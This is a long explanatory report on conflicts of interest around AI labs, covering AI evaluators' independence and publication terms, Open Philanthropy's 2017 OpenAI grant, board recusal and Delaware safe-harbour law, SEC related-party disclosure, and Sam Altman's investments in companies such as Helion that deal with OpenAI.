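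The agreement must also settle who owns the results, data and tests. A shared employee's contract with the lab may give the lab rights over what she produces, so the lab needs to waive any claim to her work for the nonprofit. SecureBio's rules address part of this problem for outside evaluators. SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and does not let companies train models on any part of its evaluations. It also withholds the answers to its other private tests and reports only summary scores, so developers cannot tune a model to particular questions.

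Ownership is of little use without the freedom to publish. A funder or lab can reasonably ask to see a draft, since it might reveal trade secrets or contain mistakes. The funder or lab should have a fixed period to comment and no power to approve the conclusions. SecureBio comes close to this. Developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research, but its four rules do not guarantee that it can publish the results.

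METR's contracts have given it more freedom to publish over time. Under earlier arrangements, it had to submit some evaluation reports for companies' approval. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies had no right to approve this report and received a courtesy draft a week before METR planned to publish it.

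The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves in the 2026 report, and any of them could leave the project without public notice before approving such information for release. A publication clause can remove a lab's veto, but an evaluator that wants to work with the lab again still has a reason to avoid offending it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and made it less willing to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

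The nonprofit should also have its own lawyer when it negotiates these terms. A lawyer who represents both sides can't advance one side's interests at the other's expense, and the lab's lawyer owes loyalty to the lab. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) reports that it advised METR on structuring its 2026 project and negotiating the agreements. This is good practice, but none of the published summaries lists separate counsel as a requirement.

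A body that hires former lab employees should ask what they signed when they left. Barnes signed a release that barred her from disparaging OpenAI, and the company later emailed her to say it would free her from that clause. She says the threat of financial penalties never affected her decisions, but that signing probably had some effect, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep agreements. Coefficient Giving's investigators must declare past employers, but its summary does not mention promises they may have made to those employers.

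### Testing the rules on Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped to oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant announcement disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

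The IRS sample policy might not have covered any of the relationships that Open Philanthropy disclosed. Housemates, advisers and unpaid board seats are not financial interests. Amodei's salary from OpenAI would matter only if a fiancée's brother counted as family, a term the sample does not define. Open Philanthropy's public disclosure therefore went further than the sample required.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, has stricter draft rules. Its *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* requires fund members to recuse themselves if they have a close family relationship or a current romantic relationship with a potential grantee. Members who live with a potential grantee may still vote, but the fund must make the tie public if it awards the grant. Under these rules, Karnofsky's living arrangements would have required only disclosure, and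 his engagement to an employee's sister would have been a borderline case. A broader draft policy, which the LTFF rules supplement, would have barred him from deciding on any further grant to OpenAI once he was on its board.

Coefficient Giving's current rules would require Karnofsky to declare these ties, but would not determine whether he had to withdraw. The legal team could ask him to do so or merely to inform the people approving the grant. The rules also discourage staff from joining grantees' boards and suggest that they act as observers instead. Open Philanthropy's earlier summary had no section on nonprofit boards.

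Open Philanthropy's case for the grant rested on the board seat. It expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and a director has more influence than a donor. Karnofsky had also defended close ties to grantees in general. In *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay quoted in the discussion of the LTFF draft, he wrote that Open Philanthropy did not "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest". He accepted that friendships between funders and grantees greatly raised the risk of biased decisions, but he thought a funder that avoided them too strictly would miss its best opportunities, because the people who know a field well tend to know each other.

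The LTFF draft's author makes a similar case against recusal. If the person who knows most about a project withdraws, there may be nobody left who can judge it, and a good project can lose its grant because its leaders got to know a funder. Critics in the same discussion reply that a recused member can still supply information and that recusal makes colleagues examine the grant more carefully. Another critic objects that Open Philanthropy later stopped disclosing most conflicts, so outsiders must assume that any decision may be biased. That critic concedes that Open Philanthropy advises only a few donors, who can ask for private details, while the LTFF's many donors depend on what it publishes.

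The case against recusal is weaker for Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant than for the LTFF's grants. The LTFF's members work part-time and can rarely spend more than an hour together on a grant, whereas an organisation considering a $30 million grant can afford to pay an outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy could also have kept its influence with recusal, since someone without family ties to OpenAI's staff could have taken the board seat.

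Karnofsky's conflict became financial after the grant. His wife, Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI in 2018 and later left to co-found Anthropic, where she is president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed a financial interest in both companies through his wife. The essay supported responsible scaling policies, under which a lab commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had published such a policy a month earlier. The disclosure let readers take his interest into account, but unlike Barnes's sale of her shares, it did not reduce the interest.

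Under the IRS sample, Amodei's equity would count as Karnofsky's own financial interest in any deal with either company, and Apollo's rule would probably keep him out of evaluations of both. But someone who helps direct AI grants can also affect a lab by funding an evaluator or a campaign group, and neither rule would deal with that. In 2022, when Karnofsky was co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and later became METR. A policy that required him to withdraw only from grants to the labs would not have covered that grant.

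## How should a board decide on a deal with an insider?

A conflict-of-interest policy can determine who must recuse themselves, but the remaining directors still have to judge the deal. They can judge it well only if they have nothing to gain from the deal, know what the alternatives cost and are free to refuse. The federal tax presumption that the price is fair covers the board's approval, but not the negotiation before it or the contract that follows.

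A hypothetical research institute has seven directors. One works for a lab, another owns shares in it, and a third is married to one of its executives. The lab offers the institute offices and computing for $4.0 million a year. Three unrelated suppliers quote $3.1 million, $3.3 million and $3.4 million.

### Who has an interest, and how large is it?

The board secretary can start by checking the supplier's name against a register of directors' jobs, shares and close relatives. The check should include the supplier's owners, because the lab might make its offer through a property company. The secretary should also ask every director about this deal, since a register can be a year out of date.

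Each tied director should then disclose the size of the interest, because a holding worth $5,000 and one worth $5 million call for different responses. The lab might value a friendly institute far more than the extra rent, so the board needs to know the value of a shareholder's whole stake and how much of her wealth it represents. The director should also disclose whether she suggested the deal or helped to shape it.

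The board can then decide who is disinterested. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025) sets out a useful test from Delaware's company law. Under this test, a director's interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. The relationship can be familial, financial or professional, among other kinds.

All three tied directors would probably fail this test. The board should also ask the other four about their ties to the lab. If one of them runs a university department that depends on the lab's grants, she may have to withdraw too. A director under discussion should leave while the others decide whether she must withdraw.

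### Keeping the tied directors out of the negotiation

Excluding the three tied directors only from the vote is too late, because by then someone has chosen the suppliers, agreed the terms and written the board paper. They should also stay out of the negotiation and not see the rival quotes or the most the institute would pay. If the lab learns that the institute would pay $3.6 million for the lab's building, it has little reason to ask for less. The tied directors can still answer written questions, with the answers going to everyone who will vote.

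The four directors without ties to the lab can handle the deal themselves or appoint some of their number as a special committee. Delaware's courts developed standards for such committees in company buyout cases, and the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) summarises those standards. The committee has to be independent, choose its advisers freely, negotiate the price with care and have the power to "say no definitively". A committee that can only advise is weaker, because the lab can wait for the full board to overrule it.

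The institute's committee needs a lawyer who does not also act for the lab, and someone who knows what computing costs. Their fees should not depend on whether the deal goes ahead. Even $50,000 for advice would be reasonable, because over five years the lab's offer would cost $3.0 million more than the most expensive rival quote and $4.5 million more than the cheapest.

### Testing the offer and making the decision

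The lab's price is 18% above the highest rival quote and 29% above the lowest. Before relying on these figures, the committee must make sure that all four suppliers have priced the same thing. Offices are fairly easy to compare, but computing offers can differ in the type of chip, the guaranteed hours and the security. The committee should ask:

- Would it be cheaper to rent offices from one supplier and computing from another?
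- What does the lab's offer include that the others lack, and what would an unrelated buyer pay for it?
- Could the lab's staff see the institute's files or the experiments it runs?
- How soon could the lab end the contract or raise the price, and what would it cost to move?
- Has anyone at the lab linked the deal to grants, jobs or access to models?
- Will the lab match the lower quotes?

If the offers are otherwise equal, the committee should refuse to pay $4.0 million. The lab might reply that its price includes early access to unreleased models. To justify the price, that access would have to be worth at least $600,000 a year to the institute, which is the difference between the lab's price and the highest rival quote. If the lab gives other researchers the same access for free, the access does not justify any of the difference.

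The lab might instead cut its price to $3.2 million, which is within the range of the other quotes, but a supplier at $3.1 million would still be cheaper. A California board would have to explain why buying from that supplier was not a better arrangement. The lab could also still evict the institute for publishing criticism of it, so the committee could reasonably pay $3.4 million to a supplier with no interest in the institute's findings.

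The minutes should record the quotes, the advice, the reasons, any dissent, and when each tied director left the meeting. Directors who write down their reasons at the time have better evidence if someone challenges the deal later. In a Delaware company, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce records that serve the same function, which might include emails.

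If the committee accepts the lab's offer, it should also decide who will manage the contract and when to review it. Directors with ties to the lab should not approve extra charges or decide whether to complain about poor service. The committee should compare the bills with the agreed price each year. It should also seek new quotes before any renewal, because a renewal is a new insider transaction. Computing prices can change quickly, so a fair price today may be a poor one in two years.

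### How Delaware courts review a conflicted deal

Delaware's rules matter because the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude are Delaware corporations. Delaware wrote them mainly for companies with shareholders, which charities don't have, but the institute can still use the rules as a model.

Delaware courts normally apply the business judgment rule, presuming that directors were faithful to their duties. If the institute's four untied directors chose the $3.4 million supplier over the $3.1 million one because its offices were more secure, a court applying this rule would be unlikely to interfere.

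Entire fairness is the strictest standard of review in company law. It requires the defendants to show that both the price and the process were fair. Suppose the three tied directors had negotiated the lab's deal and pushed it through at $4.0 million. They would struggle to show that the price was fair, because three suppliers had offered to charge less, or that the process was fair, because they had been on both sides of the deal. Such cases depend heavily on the facts, and courts often refuse to dismiss them early, so even defendants who did nothing wrong can face an expensive lawsuit.

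Section 144 of Delaware's company law lets directors and officers avoid this. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144*, the section originally protected conflicted deals from an old rule that made them void or voidable merely because of the conflict. The legislature rewrote it in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), and it now offers safe harbours against both damages and court orders to undo or change a deal. A deal with a director or officer, or with a business in which one has a stake, qualifies in any of three ways:

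- Disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Under the first option, a majority of all the disinterested directors must vote in favour, whether or not they all attend, so the institute would need three of its four untied directors. The board can count tied directors who attend towards its quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision.

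A vote alone does not guarantee protection. In August 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, ruled in *Dodiya v. Franklin* on the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands. A disinterested majority had approved the sale, but the court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a failure to meet the standard of acting in good faith and without gross negligence, according to Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026). The court ruled before any trial, so it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

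The court still dismissed the claims against every director except the two with conflicts, because the company's charter protected the others from damages for gross negligence. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) calls the facts "egregious" but the protection for directors robust. So an insider can lose the safe harbour because a committee was careless, while the committee's members pay nothing. Like the small federal tax on charity managers, this protection gives the people who approve a deal little financial reason to be careful.

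### Controlling shareholders and the 2025 rewrite

A controlling shareholder creates a harder problem because she can often replace the directors who refuse her. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors on both sides of a deal must show its "most scrupulous inherent fairness". Companies then tried two protections, an independent committee and a vote of the minority shareholders. In 1985 and 1994, the court ruled that using either one shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but that the "entire fairness" standard still applied.

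In 2014, the court allowed business judgment review of a controller's buyout if the company used both protections. In 2024, in a case about Match Group, it required both for that review in any deal where a controller stood on both sides and received a benefit that other shareholders did not share. SB 21 reversed the Match ruling for most deals.

| Type of deal | Just before the rewrite | Since March 2025 |
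|---|---|---|
| With a director or officer | Section 144 stopped the conflict alone from voiding the deal | Approval by disinterested directors or shareholders, or fairness, protects against damages and court orders |
| With a controlling shareholder | Business judgment review required both a committee and a minority vote | Either one is enough, or the deal must be fair |
| A controlling shareholder takes the company private | Business judgment review required both | Both, or the deal must be fair |

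SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controller. To qualify, a person now needs a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus management power equivalent to a majority holder's. Under earlier case law, a court could find that someone with a smaller stake controlled a particular deal. A founder and chief executive with 30% of the votes would now usually fall under the easier rule for directors and officers, unless she could choose most of the board or had an agreement with other shareholders that gave them joint control.

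The rewrite also makes a committee's independence harder to challenge. If the board has judged every member disinterested and a court later disagrees about one of them, the committee's approval can still stand, but only with the votes of a majority of the members the court does consider disinterested. Directors of listed companies are also strongly presumed to be disinterested if the board finds them independent under stock exchange rules.

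The Court of Chancery first applied this presumption in June 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*. Bare allegations about directors' pay, shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams did not overcome it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*. Technology investors and executives often have similar ties, so a plaintiff challenging a listed lab's directors would need specific facts about how those ties affect the directors.

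Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, brought the critics' case to the Delaware Supreme Court. He alleged that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho. The price rose from $107 million to $117 million by the time the deal closed. A board on which most directors had conflicts of interest had chosen the committee that approved the deal, and the minority shareholders never voted on it.

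Rutledge argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's power to remedy breaches of duty. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) notes that academics had raised similar concerns while the bill was under debate. Rutledge also objected that the law took away claims shareholders already had. SB 21 applies to past deals unless a lawsuit was pending by 17 February 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, 2025).

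The court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. It held that the Court of Chancery could still hear these claims and decide whether a deal met the conditions for a safe harbour. The legislature could change the standards for reviewing a deal, as it had previously changed company law in response to court rulings. The court did not decide whether Clearway had paid a fair price or whether SB 21 was good policy.

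Defenders of the new rule feared that companies would leave Delaware and take their fees with them. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state in the case, reports that officials and businesses stressed Delaware's position as the leading corporate home and the revenue this brings. A better argument is that entire fairness lawsuits are expensive, which can discourage deals that would benefit everyone. But even if both arguments are right, minority shareholders could be less safe than before. The older rule rested on the concern that a controller can influence both directors and shareholders, and a controller can now rely on whichever protection is easier to obtain. A board that wants outsiders to trust its decision should use both protections when the company has minority shareholders.

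### If five directors are tied, or the lab is the main donor

The institute's decision becomes much harder if five of its seven directors have ties to the lab. The table compares the votes the institute would need under Delaware's section 144 and California's self-dealing law, assuming that every tied director has a material financial interest.

| | Three tied directors | Five tied directors |
|---|---|---|
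| Directors free to vote | Four | Two |
| Delaware's section 144 | Three of the four must approve; a committee is optional | A committee of the two must approve or recommend the deal |
| California's section 5233 | All four must approve | The board cannot validly approve it, but the Attorney General or a court can |

California counts the votes as a share of the whole board, so two votes out of seven can never be enough. Delaware would accept approval by a committee of two if both members agreed. If one of them later turned out to have a tie to the lab, the approval would in effect rest on one person. Another problem is that the board appoints the committee and declares its members disinterested, and most of the board has ties to the lab.

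The institute could replace two of the tied directors, which would restore the original split of four to three. Adding directors instead would take longer, because with five tied directors still on the board, it would need four more untied ones for a majority of six out of eleven. Under Delaware law, being nominated by someone with a stake in the deal does not by itself make a director interested. Even so, the lab's allies should not choose the people who will judge its offer. The two untied directors or an outside search firm could choose them instead.

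If the lab is the main donor, the board has an institutional conflict that recusal cannot remove, even if no director has individual ties to the lab. Suppose the lab provides $6 million of the institute's $10 million annual budget. The four directors without ties to the lab would know that refusing the offer could cost the institute most of its income.

The committee should ask the lab to commit to its grant in writing for a fixed term before discussing the offices. If the lab refuses, the committee should treat the grant and the contract as one bargain. The lab would give $6 million and take back $4.0 million, leaving the institute with $2 million and the use of the lab's building and computers. If a fair price is $3.3 million, the lab's real gift is $5.3 million, and the institute should not report it as $6 million. The lab may also count as an insider under federal tax law because of its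 donations, in which case it would owe an initial tax of $175,000 on the $700,000 overpayment.

An outside reviewer can help with the price, but the institute would still depend on the lab. To reduce that dependence, the institute needs other donors and enough savings to move out. Until then, renting from an unrelated supplier at least prevents the lab from becoming the institute's landlord as well as its main source of income.

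### What a listed company must disclose

The institute could keep the deal private except for what appears on its tax return. Listed companies face stricter disclosure rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Item 404 of Regulation S-K, they must describe any deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* gives the full text.

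Related persons include directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their immediate families. Immediate family includes in-laws and anyone who shares the household, other than tenants and employees. The company must name the person, explain the interest, and give the approximate value of both the deal and the person's interest in it. For a lease, it must add up all the payments still due, so a five-year contract at $4.0 million a year would count as $20 million.

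The company must also describe its policy for approving such deals, including who applies it, what standard they use and whether it is in writing. It must identify any reportable deal that the policy did not cover or that violated the policy. Companies must describe the policy even if they have no deals to report, according to SEC staff guidance in PwC's *Section 130 Item 404*. Item 404 does not require a fair price or approval by disinterested directors, so its effect depends on investors reading the disclosure and objecting.

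Item 404 doesn't cover some large conflicts. A person generally has no reportable interest in a deal if her only link to the other side is a directorship, a stake of less than 10%, or both. Stakes held by her relatives and other related persons count towards the 10%. A listed company could therefore buy services from a lab without disclosing under Item 404 that one of the company's directors owned 3% of the lab, even if her stake were worth $3 billion. If the lab in the example were listed, and the only link were that one of its executives held an unpaid seat on the institute's board, it could also leave out its contract with the institute.

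Another exemption covers prices set by competitive bids, but the SEC's staff interpret it narrowly. In one example in PwC's *Section 230. Item 404*, a company could not use the exemption because the winning supplier had not submitted the lowest bid. In another, a company that leased equipment from a director's business could not use it because it had asked several suppliers for proposals without following formal bidding procedures. By this standard, a listed company in the institute's position could not use its three cheaper quotes to avoid disclosing a $4.0 million contract.

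The SEC may soon relax these rules. In May 2026 it proposed letting about 81% of listed companies omit the description of their approval policy. About 52% now fall outside its larger filer categories, though not all of those qualify for the exemption. Newly listed companies of any size could omit the description for five years, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026). They would still have to disclose the deals themselves. The SEC estimates that the companies left under the full rules account for 93.5% of the value of shares in public hands, but an AI lab that went public at a very high valuation would still get the five-year exemption.

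In his letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form (Georgiev 2026). He objects that lighter disclosure was meant to help companies adjust to being public, while the proposal would make it the permanent default for most of them. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold or replacing it with a broader materiality test, according to Haynes Boone (2026). A higher threshold would make little difference to a $4.0 million contract, but a materiality test is vaguer and could give companies more room to decide that an interest is immaterial.

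### When the chief executive has the conflict

Recusal works best when the conflicted person is one of several directors and such deals are rare. If the director who owns shares in the lab is also the institute's chief executive, she can leave the room for the vote and still influence the result, because she has shaped most of what the other directors know.

She might have decided that the institute needs offices and computing in the same building, which only the lab can offer. She might also have put the matter on the agenda three weeks before the current lease ends, although the other suppliers need three months to prepare. Every member of the committee could then honestly vote for the lab, because the committee would have no practical alternative.

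The staff who prepare the comparison may also be biased. The finance director depends on the chief executive for her pay and promotion, and she probably knows which supplier her boss prefers. She may describe the lab's offer generously without being told to. If the institute wants the price to be presumed fair, federal tax rules prevent subordinates from approving their boss's deal, but not from preparing the figures.

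The committee therefore has to take over well before the vote. It should write the specification, set the timetable and choose which suppliers to approach. Staff who work on the deal should report directly to the committee, which should also have a say in their next pay review. For a large contract, an outside adviser can collect the quotes instead. Someone other than the chief executive should manage the contract afterwards and report problems to the committee.

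These arrangements take up directors' time and deprive the committee of some of the knowledge of the chief executive, who may understand the institute's computing needs better than anyone. The committee can ask her for facts in writing and have an independent specialist check them, but it should not ask for her recommendation.

Even this works only if the deal can be separated from the rest of her job. If the lab supplies the institute's computers, funds its projects and appears in its research, almost every decision she makes could affect the lab. If she recused herself from all of them, she could do little of her work as chief executive. The board should then ask her to sell the shares, or to resign if she can't or won't.

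## How has OpenAI's board handled Sam Altman's outside investments?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. These holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to a document that Elon Musk's lawyers showed in court in May 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). Altman says he recuses himself and other people decide. The evidence supports this for the final decisions on some deals, but he has also proposed deals with companies he partly owns, recommended one to the board and helped to negotiate another.

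Altman's outside stakes matter more because he owns so little of OpenAI. He holds no direct equity in the company and earned $66,000 there in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

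Most chief executives of large companies own shares in their company, so they lose money if it overpays a supplier. Altman would lose little if OpenAI overpaid Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion start-up, and he would gain because he owns about a third of Helion. He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan, which gives him another reason to care about their value.

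### What the directors knew before they dismissed him

Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, many of them from his years at Y Combinator. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors were uneasy about how little they knew about his portfolio, according to Business Today. Some who voted to remove him felt that without proper disclosures they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI.

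OpenAI's board knew that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had financial interests in Helion, and neither man voted on the proposed deal with it, according to Local News Matters (2026). Altman testified that he asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, described a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from Helion. She found the idea "super out of left field" and considered it a major bet on a speculative technology.

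Zilis has worked for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But her account of the disclosure and the vote is more believable because it helps Altman.

The IRS's sample policy requires directors to disclose a stake when a deal comes up. This works for a director with two or three outside interests, but when a director has hundreds, the other directors need a full list.

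The board also learned late about a conflict involving Zilis. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022 that Musk was the father of her children, after a media outlet warned her it would report this. The board let her stay. Altman called it "a close call for me personally" and said he kept her on partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk, according to Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial for The Verge.

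It is hard to tell how much Altman's investments contributed to his dismissal. Helen Toner, who voted to remove him, cited a lack of "honesty and candor" and resistance to oversight, and much of her testimony concerned safety reviews. Another director, Tasha McCauley, cited lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. At the time, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything related to financial practices (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

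These accounts are compatible, because missing disclosures could have helped destroy the directors' trust in Altman even if no director had found an improper deal.

### The 2024 review and the stronger policy

Altman returned as chief executive within days, after more than 700 employees threatened to quit. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and acted within its discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

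WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The summary does not mention Altman's personal investments. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) pointed out that the summary also did not explain what caused the loss of trust. The summary therefore can't establish whether Altman had disclosed enough, and OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

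Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, and three new outside directors joined at the same time. OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the House Oversight Committee (2026), the new board also had an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The House committee has asked OpenAI for its policies.

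The Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had never made the details of these safeguards public. The most important missing detail is whether Altman recuses himself when a deal is first discussed or only at the vote.

### What the trial established

Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab. In *Musk v. Altman*, he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages and the removal of both men. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS).

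The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman's investments had harmed OpenAI. But the trial produced sworn testimony and a list of his holdings, which the public had not seen before. Musk's lawyers chose much of this evidence to damage Altman. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

The list covers nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's largest holdings were $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. The others were the chipmaker Cerebras, Reddit (whose shares he had sold by the end of 2025), the device maker Humane, the software companies Lattice and Software Applications, and the drug company Formation Bio.

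A list of this kind misses some conflicts. It leaves out Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company Altman helped found, presumably because he holds no equity in it. It also leaves out the rocket maker Stoke Space. Altman approached Stoke in the summer of 2025 and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake, and his husband had invested in the company through their family office, according to Business Today. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. Stoke would not appear on a list of OpenAI's business partners because no deal followed, but the conflict arose as soon as Altman proposed the purchase.

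Altman also answered questions about OpenAI's start-up fund, where he had been general partner, the role that legally controls a fund. He testified that this was temporary and that he never received money from the fund. His lack of OpenAI equity was supposed to keep his finances separate from the company's, but by his account it was also why he took the role. According to Lopatto and Field, he said he was the only member of the executive team without equity, and that choosing anyone who had it would have caused tax problems.

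### Brockman's ties to Altman

Brockman, who might seem the obvious executive to take over if Altman withdraws from a decision, testified that he also owned shares in Helion and Cerebras. He held the Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

Brockman also owns part of Altman's family office. Altman gave him the stake in 2017, when it was worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, learned of the arrangement from Altman and warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam". When Musk's lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

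Because of this stake, Brockman can gain from an investment he does not own directly. If the family office holds shares in a supplier, he has an interest in that supplier's contract with OpenAI. A policy that required him to disclose only his own shares would not reveal this interest.

His stake in OpenAI, however, was worth almost $30 billion, which gives him a far stronger financial reason than Altman has to protect the company from overpaying. If a bad deal cut OpenAI's value by 0.1%, he would lose about $30 million on paper. Musk's side could still argue that the gift made him reluctant to oppose Altman. The board can avoid the question by giving such decisions to directors who have no financial ties to either man.

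### The main deals

The table lists the main deals. "Court" means testimony or a document from the trial, "company" means a public statement by one of the companies, and "press" means a news report. A dash means none of these sources establishes the point.

| Company | Altman's stake and role | What OpenAI agreed or considered | Who recused and who approved | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
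| Helion | About a third, worth $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 (court); invested $375 million in 2021 and chaired the board (press); left the board in March 2026 (company) | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 (court); right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035 (press); rejected investment of about $500 million (press) | Altman and Brockman did not vote on an early proposal (court); Altman says he recused himself from the 2024 deal (court) | Who approved the signed agreements, and what OpenAI paid |
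| Reddit | Over $600 million when it listed in 2024 (press); on its board until 2022 (press); sold by the end of 2025 (court) | Data and advertising partnership, May 2024 (company), worth $200 million (press) | Independent board approved (company); Altman recused himself from the decision (company) but took part in negotiations (court) | How far he shaped the terms |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million (court) | $10 billion computing deal (press); talks about buying the company (court) | — | Who approved the deal, and the size of Brockman's stake |
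| Retro Biosciences | $258 million (court) | Partnership (press) | Altman says he recuses himself from all such deals (court) | Terms, and who approved them |
| Merge Labs | No equity; helped to found it and sits on its board (press) | Investment and joint AI work, announced in January 2026 (press) | — | Amount, terms, and who approved them |
| Rain AI | Not on the list of holdings (court) | — | — | Any current stake or agreement |

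Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman has backed, is the hardest of these cases to assess. The court document covered only companies that had already done business with OpenAI, so Rain AI's absence from it does not rule out a conflict.

### Helion

The critics' case is strongest for Helion. Altman first invested about a decade ago, put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round in 2021, and chaired the company's board until March 2026. GeekWire reported that he acknowledged in court spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI during that time securing energy and computing. Helion was developing a possible source of that energy, so the conflict affected a central part of his job, not just occasional votes.

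The 2024 agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power from Helion in the future. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer asked what Altman's recusal from Helion's dealings with OpenAI meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

This recusal was narrow because by then Altman had already suggested the partnership and recommended it to the board. The directors could still refuse, but they were considering a deal their chief executive had proposed with his own company. A stricter rule would have let him disclose the opportunity in writing and left someone else to judge whether OpenAI needed fusion power.

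Altman later proposed a larger deal, in which OpenAI would provide roughly half of the $1 billion or so that Helion was seeking, according to Business Today. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The proposed terms implied that Helion was worth about $35 billion, over six times the figure investors had last put on it.

At that price, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion. Altman's existing stake would have risen from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion on paper. He could not have sold the whole stake at that price, but the higher valuation would have helped him borrow against it.

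OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, turning down its own chief executive on a deal worth billions to him. This is the best evidence that its safeguards work. Altman also stayed out of the formal decision. But some employees who doubted Helion's technology avoided an internal channel set up to discuss the investment, because they feared their messages could end up in court. If staff are afraid to put their doubts in writing, the board can't rely on them for frank advice.

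OpenAI instead obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This is probably the March 2026 agreement, whose details Altman said he did not know. If that is true, it suggests he was less involved in this deal than in the earlier ones.

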